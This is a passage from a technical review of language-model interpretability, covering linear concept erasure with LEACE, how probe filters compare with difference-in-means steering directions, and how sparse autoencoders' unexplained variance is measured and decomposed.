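Erasure is a stricter test of a direction than steering, because it has a precise criterion for success. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear predictor of a concept can beat a constant guess if and only if the mean activation is the same for every value of the concept. This holds for all the usual losses because they are convex, so the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at its average prediction. If the classes have the same mean activation, a linear predictor has the same average prediction for all of them, so it can do no better than a constant.

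For a concept that is either present or absent, erasing it linearly therefore means closing the difference in means. Many edits do this, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) chooses the one that changes the activations least on average. With a for the difference in means and μ for the overall mean activation, its formula reduces to

x − a·[w·(x − μ)]/(w·a), where w = Σ_x⁻¹a

The filter w measures how much of the concept each activation contains, and the edit removes that amount along the pattern a. Only the filter depends on the covariance matrix.

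In the two-input model, an activation with concept strength y and distractor strength ε is (y + ε, ε). If y and ε both average zero, the filter (1, −1) recovers y exactly, and subtracting y·(1, 0) leaves the full distractor, (ε, ε). An ordinary perpendicular projection that removes everything along (1, 0) would leave (0, ε). This also erases the concept, but it sets one of the distractor's two entries to zero. If the distractor is legal language, the model loses information it needs.

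Belrose and colleagues found signs of this damage in seven LLaMA and Pythia language models. They removed all linearly readable information about parts of speech from the input to every layer, then measured the models' loss in predicting text, in bits per byte. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between activation entries. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. SAL raised the loss more than LEACE in every model, so a researcher who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the models rely on parts of speech. SAL also lacks LEACE's correction for the mean, so the failure to adjust for correlations may not explain the whole difference.

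Steering methods also often ignore the covariance. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that erasing a concept with a steering vector is a special case of LEACE in which the activations have zero mean and equal variance in every direction. Real activations don't meet these conditions, so the edit removes more than necessary.

Perfect linear erasure makes the class means equal, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear readout can still have a high AUROC. Suppose a readout is always 0 on examples without the concept, while on examples with the concept it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest. Both means are 0, yet the readout ranks an example with the concept above one without it 90% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.9.

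### Why the difference in means is a safe way to edit

EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, used similar reasoning to explain Marks and Tegmark's results in a blog post. If we knew the weights β with which the model reads the concept, steering would be easy, because a push of fixed length changes the readout most when it lies along β. But we don't know β, and the model's concept may differ slightly from the labelled one.

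EleutherAI assumed only that the model's readout is linear and predicts the labels better than a constant does. Any such readout must have β·δ > 0. Otherwise its average prediction would be no higher for examples with the concept than for those without it, and by the same averaging argument as before, it couldn't beat a constant. Adding δ therefore raises every such readout. Any direction that doesn't lie along δ has a component perpendicular to it, and some readouts with β·δ > 0 depend so heavily on that component that adding the direction lowers them. For example, adding the filter (1, −1) lowers the readout (1, 2).

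This worst-case guarantee is weak. It fixes the sign of the change but not its size, since β·δ can be arbitrarily small. It also allows side effects, because if the difference in means also contains a correlated concept, the edit changes that concept too. The guarantee makes the difference in means a sensible default when nobody knows how a model reads a concept, but another vector may steer better in a given model.

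Even erasure doesn't need the covariance if the label of every example is known, because the label then replaces the filter in determining how much to remove. EleutherAI shows in a later post that the smallest edit in this case shifts examples with the concept one way along δ and the others the opposite way, each by half the length of δ when the classes are balanced. But because the edit depends on the label, it can leave traces of the concept that a nonlinear network can detect. In preliminary experiments, networks trained on the edited activations often recovered the concept better than networks trained on the originals.

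### Between the filter and the difference in means

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, because comparing only two can't show whether one in between would steer better. They studied truthfulness, using answers to TruthfulQA questions, and sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews. For each model and concept, they computed a least-squares filter's direction at 13 values of its L2 penalty λ, plus the difference in means, which the filter's direction approaches as λ grows. They expressed λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension within the two classes.

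Detection worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. This is good evidence for distractors in language models. If the variation within each class were isotropic, correcting for its covariance couldn't improve detection. The improvement means that the activations vary strongly along the difference in means for reasons other than the label, and that other directions contain information that helps cancel this variation. Some of the improvement may be due to sampling error in the class means, which is largest in the directions where the activations vary most.

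To compare steering directions on equal terms, Sadeghi and Becker chose each push so that it changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same average amount on 200 neutral sentences. They then measured how far the push moved the model toward true answers over false ones, or toward positive words over negative ones. In all six combinations, the best steering directions lay closer to the difference in means than the best probes did. In a sweep over ten layers of each model, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference in means as the best probe was in 59 of 60 cases.

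The amount a filter loses is less consistent. In the main experiment, the steering prompts differed from the texts used to fit the directions. For sentiment, the probe used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 and the words "Overall, the experience was". Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the experiment with matching texts. The table shows each steering effect divided by that of the difference in means. They chose the "best direction" on one half of the test data and measured its effect on the other.

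| Concept and model | Filter (λ = τ), main texts | Filter (λ = τ), matched texts | Best direction, main texts | Best direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
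| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

The difference in means is a strong choice but not always the best one. With matched texts, the filter had between about a fifth and a half of the effect of the difference in means in five of the six cases. The filter did better for truthfulness in Gemma, but Sadeghi and Becker attribute the high ratios there mainly to a weaker baseline, because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the effect of the difference in means from 0.56 to 0.19. The gains from intermediate directions mostly disappeared for sentiment, though a 31% advantage remained in Qwen.

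In most of these cases, the filter was weak because its cosine similarity with the difference in means was only 0.25 to 0.46, so most of the push went in other directions. Holding the side effect fixed allowed a push along the filter to be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, but that wasn't enough to compensate. Sadeghi and Becker predicted the steering effects by assuming that only the part of the push along the difference in means changes behaviour. Across the 14 directions, their predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00. The predicted sizes were less accurate, especially in Gemma, whose difference in means has a large component that helps with neither detection nor steering.

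This result differs somewhat from the danger in the two-input model, where pushing along the filter moves the concept strongly but also disturbs the distractor. In the language models, pushing along the filter disturbed neutral text less than an equally long push along the difference in means, but it also changed the concept less. If later layers read truthfulness with the same filter as the probe, pushing along that filter would have been the most efficient way to steer. They seem to read it differently. A researcher who steers with a probe's weights therefore assumes that the model uses the concept in the way that's best for detecting it, and that assumption looks wrong for truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen.

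In this comparison, Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than dimensions, so they couldn't compute the fully optimal filter. They also didn't test probes trained in the usual way, and they measured shifts in probability rather than whether the model's answers changed. Tests on neutral sentences may also miss side effects on the task itself, such as the loss of legal language in the French example.

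### Where the choice of direction mattered less

Sadeghi and Becker also found cases where the filter steered about as well as the difference in means. They fitted directions for questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts, then steered the three models toward saying they didn't know. On questions where the model gave varying wrong answers, the filter raised the share of abstentions by 32 percentage points in LLaMA, compared with 44 for the difference in means. In Qwen the figures were 28 and 30, and in Gemma both were 18. Over all questions, the filter did measurably worse only in LLaMA, by 2 points.

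They also moved directions from one model to another with linear maps fitted on neutral text. Filters and patterns need different maps, for the same reason that they scale in opposite ways when units change. If M predicts model B's activations from model A's, a steering direction δ in A becomes Mδ in B, but a probe's filter must be multiplied by the transpose of the map from B to A. For truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of B's own probe, and the transferred difference in means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. The difference in means kept a smaller share than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria fixed in advance. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may have weakened the steering.

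Direct measurements of both the filter and the pattern in the same language model are still scarce. The largest set here comes from Mehrafarin and Konstas, who trained 150 probes and found that the filters were typically 73 to 77 degrees from their patterns. Because of Haufe's argument, they built their steering directions from class means. They didn't steer with the filters, so we can't tell from the angles how much worse the filters would have done.

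Their steering results do show that the right formula may not be enough. The probes predicted which copied activations would produce the right answer with an average AUROC of 0.84 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Mehrafarin and Konstas then built a direction for each question by subtracting only half the mean of its unsuccessful activations from the mean of its successful ones. Rotating one activation toward this direction raised accuracy from 46% to 85% in LLaMA and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy was 46% in LLaMA and 50% in Qwen, no better than without steering.

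## How much of an activation do sparse autoencoders leave unexplained?

Probes and steering vectors deal with one concept at a time, so the rest of the activation matters only as interference. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to reconstruct the whole activation, and Engels and colleagues call whatever it misses dark matter. Published estimates of the unexplained variance range from less than 0.1% to more than a third. Much of that spread comes from how researchers calculate the figure, not from differences between the networks.

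### The fraction of variance unexplained

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, x̄ is the mean activation, and E averages over tokens. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction. An FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the mean, and a worse SAE scores above 1. "Variance explained" is 1 − FVU.

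Suppose activations encode two properties, one in each coordinate, and take four equally common values: (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Their mean is (0, 0) and each has a squared length of 10. An SAE with dictionary entries only for (1, 0) and (−1, 0) reconstructs the first coordinate exactly and leaves the second at zero. Every residual then has a squared length of 1, so the FVU is 1/10. The SAE explains 90% of the variance even though it loses the second property entirely, because FVU weights each direction by its variance.

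Labs also differ in how they prepare activations before applying the formula. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each activation's entries and then scale the activation to length 1, so that a few unusually long activations can't dominate the result.

### How the error falls as dictionaries grow

At a fixed number of active latents, the error in Gao and colleagues' experiments follows a power law plus a constant:

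L(n) = A·n^−α + c

where n is the number of latents in the dictionary. They fitted this to SAEs trained on GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network, and let A, α and c depend on k, the number of latents active at once. For k = 64, their published coefficients give

L(n) = 1.79·n^−0.19 + 0.19

This predicts an FVU of about 0.31 for a dictionary of 1 million latents, 0.26 for 16 million and 0.22 for 1 billion. Halving the power-law part takes about 37 times as many latents. At 16 million latents, the size of the largest SAE they trained, the constant already makes up about 70% of the predicted error. (The law describes SAEs trained until they stop improving, and they ran out of computing time to do this for the largest one.)

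Allowing more active latents improves reconstruction. Going from k = 32 to k = 128 lowers the constant from 0.20 to 0.18 and raises α from 0.16 to 0.22, so error falls faster as the dictionary grows. The law holds only while k is small, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions.

Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to SAEs for layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Shi and colleagues give the result as 0.186 + 2.708·n^−0.317. The constant, 0.186, is almost the same as for GPT-4, but the models and types of SAE differ, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

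### Why the constant is not a measured floor

Nobody has trained an SAE large enough to reach the constant. Researchers infer it from how the curve bends over the sizes they have tried, and a different curve might bend the same way over those sizes and then keep falling.

There is also reason to think the constant can't be a true limit. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary, though useless for interpretation, could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, because it would have a latent for every possible direction. They therefore initially expected no constant, but kept it because the fits were substantially worse without it.

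They suspect that activations contain unstructured noise. More broadly, activations may contain components with different amounts of structure, with the error falling more slowly on the less structured ones. To see how well an SAE reconstructs pure noise, they trained SAEs with k = 32 on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small. The error fell with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations.

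Making a dictionary 1,000 times bigger reduces the error by 83% if the exponent is −0.26, but by only 24% if it is −0.04. At −0.04, halving the error takes about 34 million times as many latents. If activations contained both kinds of component, the total error would fall quickly at first and then flatten. A power law plus a constant would fit this curve well over any trainable range of sizes, even though the error would never stop falling.

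The control shows that noise could produce the bend, but not that activations contain such noise, because any component with a slow enough exponent would have the same effect. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that noise might arise because a network sees too few examples of rare inputs to learn precise activations for them. They found that different models represent common English words more similarly than rarer ones, with a trend that fits ordinary sampling error. If this noise matters for SAEs, rare words should be harder to reconstruct. But differences between models are only indirect evidence about what an SAE leaves out of one model's activations.

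### Curved features

Another possible explanation, which doesn't require noise, is that some features have several dimensions. The days of the week, for example, could lie around a circle. Suppose a feature's values are the points on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active at a time. But the standard sparsity penalty grows with the sum of the latents' strengths. A point at 45 degrees needs two latents with strengths of 0.71 each, for a sum of 1.41, while a single latent in that direction would need a strength of only 1. With eight evenly spaced latents, the largest sum needed for any point drops to 1.08. Adding latents therefore keeps lowering the training loss even when the reconstruction is already exact.

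Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on such a circle and found that the SAE could use dozens of latents to represent it before the loss levelled off. They worry that an SAE may use ever more latents to cover common "feature manifolds", their term for features with several dimensions, instead of finding rarer features.

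To work out when this happens, they treat training as a problem of dividing N latents among features. Rank the features by frequency and let feature i occur on a share pᵢ of tokens, proportional to i^−(1+α). (This α describes how quickly frequencies fall, and differs from the exponent in the scaling law above.) If feature i gets nᵢ latents, the loss remaining on it is L(nᵢ), and the SAE minimises

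Σ pᵢ·L(nᵢ)

An ordinary one-dimensional feature that is either on or off needs only one latent. An SAE with N latents then finds the N most common features, and the loss falls toward its minimum as N^−α. For a manifold, the loss with n latents is assumed to be L(n) = n^−β. If β is small, the loss falls slowly, so there is still something to gain from the thousandth latent.

If every feature is a manifold of this kind, the best division is one in which an extra latent would help every feature equally. The gain from an extra latent is roughly β·pᵢ·nᵢ^−(1+β), and setting this equal for all features gives

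nᵢ proportional to i^−(1+α)/(1+β)

When β is larger than α, this falls slowly enough with i that the latents spread over more features as the dictionary grows, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. When β is smaller than α, the most common features take up a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary gets, so the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, for example, multiplying the number of latents by 10 multiplies the number of features found by 6.8.

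A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, α was 0.5 and β was much smaller. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because about 97 million latents went to the manifold. If real SAEs behaved like this, Olah's rare features would be even harder to find than their rarity suggests.

Michaud and colleagues don't claim that real SAEs do. Nobody knows α or β for a real network, and their model assumes that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature, which they acknowledge is false in practice. Their toy experiments also give a reason for optimism, because the SAEs stopped adding latents early when the points varied in their distance from the centre as well as their position around it. SAEs might do the same for real features that vary in strength.

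In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws layer by layer to 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The exponent varied considerably between layers. In the 9B model, a measure of the curvature of the set of activations explained 93% of this variation, and still predicted 87% when they left out one layer at a time.

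They also trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds in which curvature and dimension varied independently, because the two rise and fall together in real networks. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as dictionaries grew, and curvature alone 9%. For the error at the largest dictionary size, curvature explained 51% of the variation and dimension 23%. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly, which isn't surprising because no manifold had more than 16 dimensions and each SAE could use 32 latents at once.

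These results make it plausible that geometry slows scaling in Gemma 2, but they don't test whether latents concentrate on a few common features. They also provide little evidence about whether the error has a floor, because most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, and two points can't determine a curve with a constant term. Only six layers had enough sizes to estimate the constant. The estimates were higher where curvature and dimension were higher. Zaher and colleagues call this pattern suggestive and leave open whether the error would persist in an infinitely large dictionary. Shi and colleagues note that curvature alone doesn't imply a floor, since more latents can approximate a curved shape ever more closely.

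### When one direction dominates the variance

In the four-activation example, suppose the first number were ten times as large, giving the activations (30, 1), (30, −1), (−30, 1) and (−30, −1). The same dictionary would make the same errors, but its FVU would drop from 10% to 0.11%, because each activation would have a squared length of 901.

Many language models have a direction like this because of massive activations, a few activation entries that become very large on certain tokens, usually the first. In most layers of GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the first token's activation is more than ten times as long as those of other tokens. These tokens act as attention sinks, which means that the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, focuses on them when there is little to move.

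Delisle and Tan worked out what this does to FVU. Let w be the share of variance along the first principal component. The part of the residual along this component is perpendicular to the rest, so their squared lengths add, and the total FVU is a weighted average:

FVU_total = w·FVU_top + (1 − w)·FVU_rest

The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B had a total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.037%, but their FVU outside the top component was 33.0%. Everything outside that component can therefore hold at most about 0.11% of the variance, because a larger share would push the total FVU above 0.037%. The top component's measured share is 99.888%. Because the SAEs reconstruct it almost perfectly, the total FVU is about 890 times smaller than the FVU of everything else.

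The table gives their results for middle layers, with 64 active latents and dictionaries with four times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. The last column is for SAEs trained with a correction they call a bypass.

| Model | Variance in top component | Total FVU | FVU outside top component | The same, with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
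| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

The Gemma-2-9B SAEs have the highest total FVU in the table. The Qwen SAEs have the lowest total FVU but the highest FVU outside the top component. Delisle and Tan summarise the range as 12–33%, using a slightly different sample from the table's. These SAEs were small and were trained on only 5 million different tokens, so the figures aren't the best that SAEs can do. In a separate GPT-2 experiment, doubling the dictionary lowered the FVU outside the top component from 14.9% to 13.1%, and doubling the active latents to 128 lowered it to 11.3%.

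The bypass removes the top component from each activation, trains the SAE on what is left, and adds the component back to the reconstruction. It reduced the error outside the top component by 34% in Qwen but by less than 5% in every other model. The gain probably comes from freeing latents that would otherwise represent the top component. On tokens with massive activations, ordinary SAEs for Qwen, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with that component. The bypass uses one extra number per token, but cutting its active latents to 63 preserved nearly all of the gain in Qwen. For most models, then, the main problem is the measurement. Even a corrected SAE leaves a substantial part of the activation unexplained.

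Leaving out the first token fixes the measurement in some models. It cuts the top component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, but in Qwen the share stays at 99.7%. Text length also matters, because the first token makes up a smaller part of a longer text. For one published Pythia-160M SAE, total FVU was 2.4% on 128-token texts and 11.9% on 2,049-token texts, while FVU outside the top component hardly changed, from 19.4% to 17.8%.

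Excluding the top component isn't always enough, either. The training data for Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs for newer Qwen models, left out extremely long activations. When Delisle and Tan tested one of these SAEs on all tokens, its total FVU was 102%, worse than guessing the mean, and its FVU outside the top component was about 17,800%. Removing the 0.8% of tokens with the longest activations brought both figures down to about 24–25%, so an FVU is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it covers.

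Massive activations also occur in image models. In DINOv2, the top component holds 96% of the variance. An SAE trained on it had a total FVU of 1.3% but left 34% of the variance outside that component unexplained. A version of DINOv2 with registers, which are extra tokens where the network can store intermediate results, has no dominant component. Its SAEs had a much higher total FVU, 43%, but their FVU outside the top component was only moderately higher, at 44%.

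### Why published figures don't match

The table shows the four published "dark matter" figures that Shi and colleagues warn against comparing, each restated as the part left unexplained.

| Model | What the figure counts | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | Variance of activations | At most 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Variance, extrapolated to an infinite dictionary | 18.6% |
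| An 18-layer language model | Influence along paths that pass through a reconstruction error | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts for which researchers found no satisfying explanation | About 75% |

The 39% comes from circuit tracing, which follows influence from the input tokens through latents to the model's output. The latents belong to a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reproduces a network's computation instead of its activations. An error term makes up any difference between the transcoder and the network, and a path counts as explained only if it avoids every error term. Explained paths carried 61% of the influence with the cross-layer transcoder, leaving 39% unexplained, compared with 37% carried when each layer had a separate transcoder.

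Most of the cross-layer transcoder's improvement could come from shorter paths rather than from explaining more of the network. The score for single connections rose only from 78% to 80%, while the average path shrank from 3.7 steps to 2.3. As a rough check, if each step avoids errors independently, a path of 3.7 steps would avoid them all with probability 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, and a path of 2.3 steps with probability 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60. Those are close to the reported scores.

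The figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku depends on which prompts the researchers tried and what they found satisfying, and they say it is hard to quantify.

### Current estimates

The most comparable estimates come from Delisle and Tan, who tested public SAEs from several laboratories on the same Wikipedia articles. Most of these SAEs are larger and better trained than Delisle and Tan's own. The table shows one SAE from a middle or later layer of each model.

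| Model and layer | Latents in dictionary | Active latents | Total FVU | FVU outside top component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 (scaled activations) | 131,072 | 32 | 14.6% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | 74 | 17.7% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 65,536 | 60 | 11.3% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 131,072 | 58 | 17.5% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 131,072 | 35 | 31.8% | 32.5% |
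| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 (longest activations removed) | 65,536 | 50 | 32.9% | 33.7% |

Outside the top component, these SAEs leave about a seventh to a third of the variance unexplained. This fraction varies between models partly because their SAEs differ in sparsity. In the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, an SAE of the same size with 110 active latents leaves 22.7% unexplained instead of 27.2%, so the Llama SAE would probably leave less unexplained if it had more than 35 active latents.

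Estimates for larger models are rougher. The scaling law for GPT-4 predicts a total FVU of about 26% with 16 million latents and 64 active, measured on activations scaled to equal length. Templeton and colleagues report an FVU of at most 35% for Claude 3 Sonnet with fewer than 300 active latents, but they don't separate out the top component.

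## What does the unexplained part consist of?

Public SAEs leave about a seventh to a third of the variance outside the top principal component unexplained, but we can't tell from that fraction what is missing. The residual might be features missing from the dictionary, in which case larger dictionaries should help. It might be dense structure, which a sparse dictionary represents badly, or error from approximating a curved feature with straight directions. It might also be fitting error, where the dictionary has an entry for a feature but the SAE gets its direction or strength wrong.

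Engels and colleagues made the most direct attempt to separate these explanations. They couldn't observe the true features, so they started from a model of what activations contain and measured how well linear regression could predict the residual.

### A model of the residual

The model is a weaker version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which only some features have directions:

x = Σ yᵢaᵢ + dense(x)

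Here aᵢ is the direction of feature i, and yᵢ is its strength, which is zero on most tokens. The dense term covers everything else, such as Gaussian noise, nonlinear features or anything that doesn't fit into a few linear dimensions. Engels and colleagues assume that an SAE with m latents learns the m most common features, with some mistakes. The residual is then

x − x̂ = missing features + dense(x) + introduced error

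The introduced error is the true contribution of the learned features minus the SAE's approximation of it. If the French feature has strength 2 and the French latent has activation 1.8, the introduced error is 0.2 times the French direction. Curved features have no separate term. They count as dense structure if the SAE doesn't capture them and as introduced error if it approximates them badly.

We can measure only the sum of these terms, but some should be easier to predict than others. In the earlier example with activations (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), an SAE with entries only for the first coordinate left residuals of (0, 1) and (0, −1). A linear map that deletes the first coordinate and keeps the second predicts these residuals exactly. A linear map can also predict any missing features and dense structure that lie in directions perpendicular to the learned features. Introduced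 error comes from an encoder that switches latents on and off nonlinearly, so Engels and colleagues assume that no linear map can predict this error.

### Predicting the residual from the activation

They tested 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They dropped the first 200 tokens of every text because early tokens are easier to reconstruct, which also removed the massive activations that usually occur on the first token. That left about 247,000 activations, 150,000 for fitting the regressions and 97,000 for testing them.

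Engels and colleagues used a regression to predict the squared length of the residual from the activation. They report that it explained 70–95% of the variance, although the share was low in the first few layers and dropped steeply in the last few. Simpler predictors, such as the activation's length, the number of active latents or the model's loss, did much worse. The token's identity was a better predictor than the activation, but only in the first few layers.

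It may seem odd that a linear map can predict a squared length. Suppose the residual is a sum of perpendicular features, each either off or on at a fixed strength. If two such features have strengths 3 and 2, the possible residuals apart from zero are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 2), with squared lengths 9, 4 and 13. A readout with weights (3, 2) gives exactly these numbers. If the strengths vary, the match is no longer perfect. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the correlation is 3/√11, or about 0.90, so a linear readout would explain 82% of the variance. (The paper gives a correlation of 0.73 for this case, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.)

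We'd therefore expect residuals to have a predictable length if they consisted mostly of missing sparse features. But a predictable length is weak evidence for missing features, because if an SAE reconstructs computer code badly for any reason, a readout that detects code will predict longer residuals.

Another regression used a matrix to predict the residual itself, mapping the whole activation to the whole residual. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, with lower values for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active latents. These percentages are averages over the entries of the activation, which Shi and colleagues warn are not the same as the share of total variance explained. For example, if a regression explains 90% of the variance in an entry with variance 1 and 10% in an entry with variance 100, the average is 50%, but the regression explains only 11% of the total variance.

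Shrinkage could also make residuals predictable. If an SAE's reconstructions were correct except for being 10% too short, the residual would be a tenth of the activation, which a linear map predicts perfectly although no feature is missing. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. But if shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted residual would point along the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, and Engels and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.5. A component missing from the reconstruction would give exactly 0.5 if it were perpendicular to the reconstruction and had a quarter of the activation's squared length. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) measured how much a uniform rescaling would improve Gemma Scope's reconstructions and also found minimal shrinkage.

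### Linear and nonlinear error

The part of the residual that the matrix predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. Every activation is then a sum:

x = reconstruction + linear error + nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues measured the nonlinear error's variance as a fraction of the activation's variance. In a middle layer of each Gemma model, with the number of active latents held fixed, this fraction stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, while the linear error shrank. Allowing more active latents reduced the nonlinear error. In four other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, but there were too few SAEs for those layers to be sure of the trend.

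If nonlinear error is constant, larger dictionaries reduce only the linear error. Engels and colleagues interpret the part that larger dictionaries recover as missing features. They estimate dense structure as the linear error that would remain with an infinitely large dictionary.

Their figures allow a rough breakdown of the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For an SAE with 16,384 latents, about 60 of them active, the fitted scaling curve gives an FVU of 0.31. Linear and nonlinear error were about equal in this SAE, so each accounts for roughly 0.155. The curve levels off at 0.186, which leaves about 0.125 for missing features. Subtracting the nonlinear error from 0.186 leaves about 0.03 for dense structure. This last estimate is a small difference between two much larger numbers, one of which, 0.186, is extrapolated. If the curve levelled off at 0.155, the dense share would be zero.

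Nonlinear error measures how far an SAE's output departs from a linear function of its input. Its existence doesn't show that activations contain nonlinear features. The reconstruction is the activation minus the residual, and the activation is a linear function of itself. So the part of the residual that the best linear map can't predict is also the part of the reconstruction that the best linear map can't predict, with its sign reversed. Principal component analysis is linear, so it would have no nonlinear error no matter what it left out.

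### Do the two kinds of error behave differently?

Engels and colleagues repeated the length test on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. The squared length of the nonlinear error was clearly harder to predict, which suggests that it contains fewer sparse features. They then trained a new SAE on each part of the residual from the SAE with 16,384 latents, using about 100 million tokens. The new SAE for linear error had an FVU of about 0.54, compared with 0.59 for nonlinear error.

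Llama 3.1 70B was also used to test whether the new latents were interpretable. It wrote an explanation for each of 1,000 latents from each new SAE, then used the explanation to predict whether the latent would be active on other text. Latents from the SAE trained on linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher.

These results agree with each other, but the gaps between the new SAEs are modest and the comparison favours linear error, which is a matrix multiplied by the activation. If the activation is a sum of sparse features, then so is the linear error, with each feature's direction changed by the matrix. This holds even if the matrix only describes mistakes about features the SAE already has. It's more surprising that the new SAE left over half of the linear error unexplained. The missing features may be so rare that 100 million tokens contain few examples of each, or much of the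 linear error may be dense.

Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the residual affect the model's predictions. Replacing activations in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with SAE reconstructions raised the model's loss, and adding back either part reversed some of the increase. The reduction in loss was roughly proportional to the size of the part, perhaps slightly more for linear error. This result leaves open where the nonlinear error comes from, because an error introduced by the SAE would also damage predictions.

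Engels and colleagues also tested whether the encoder causes the nonlinear error. An SAE's encoder chooses all its latents in a single step, so it might choose badly even from a good dictionary. They replaced it with gradient pursuit, a slower method that adds latents greedily, and kept the number of latents per token the same. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but nonlinear error hardly changed. A poor choice of latents therefore seems to explain little of the nonlinear error, unless gradient pursuit makes similar mistakes. The lower total FVU also doesn't necessarily mean that the chosen latents are more accurate. Shi and colleagues describe tests on artificial data in which related encoders reconstructed activations well by exploiting overlaps between the true directions, without recovering those directions.

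Information from earlier in the network helped more. The activation at layer 20 is the sum of the previous layer's activation and the outputs of an attention block and a feed-forward block. SAE reconstructions of these inputs predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error, which by definition a linear map of the layer-20 activation can't predict. The SAEs for those inputs may have captured some of what the layer-20 SAE missed, or their errors may be related to its errors.

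### Where the split can go wrong

Shi and colleagues object that the method depends on the introduced error being linearly unpredictable. If some of it is predictable, the estimate of dense structure is too high. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix.

The assumption can fail when an SAE learns a slightly wrong direction for a feature. Suppose French lies along (1, 0), but the SAE has learned (1, 0.1). Even if the latent's activation equals French's strength y, the residual is (0, −0.1y). A linear map that can recover y predicts this residual exactly, so the whole error counts as linear. If larger dictionaries make the same mistake, the method will wrongly count the error as dense structure.

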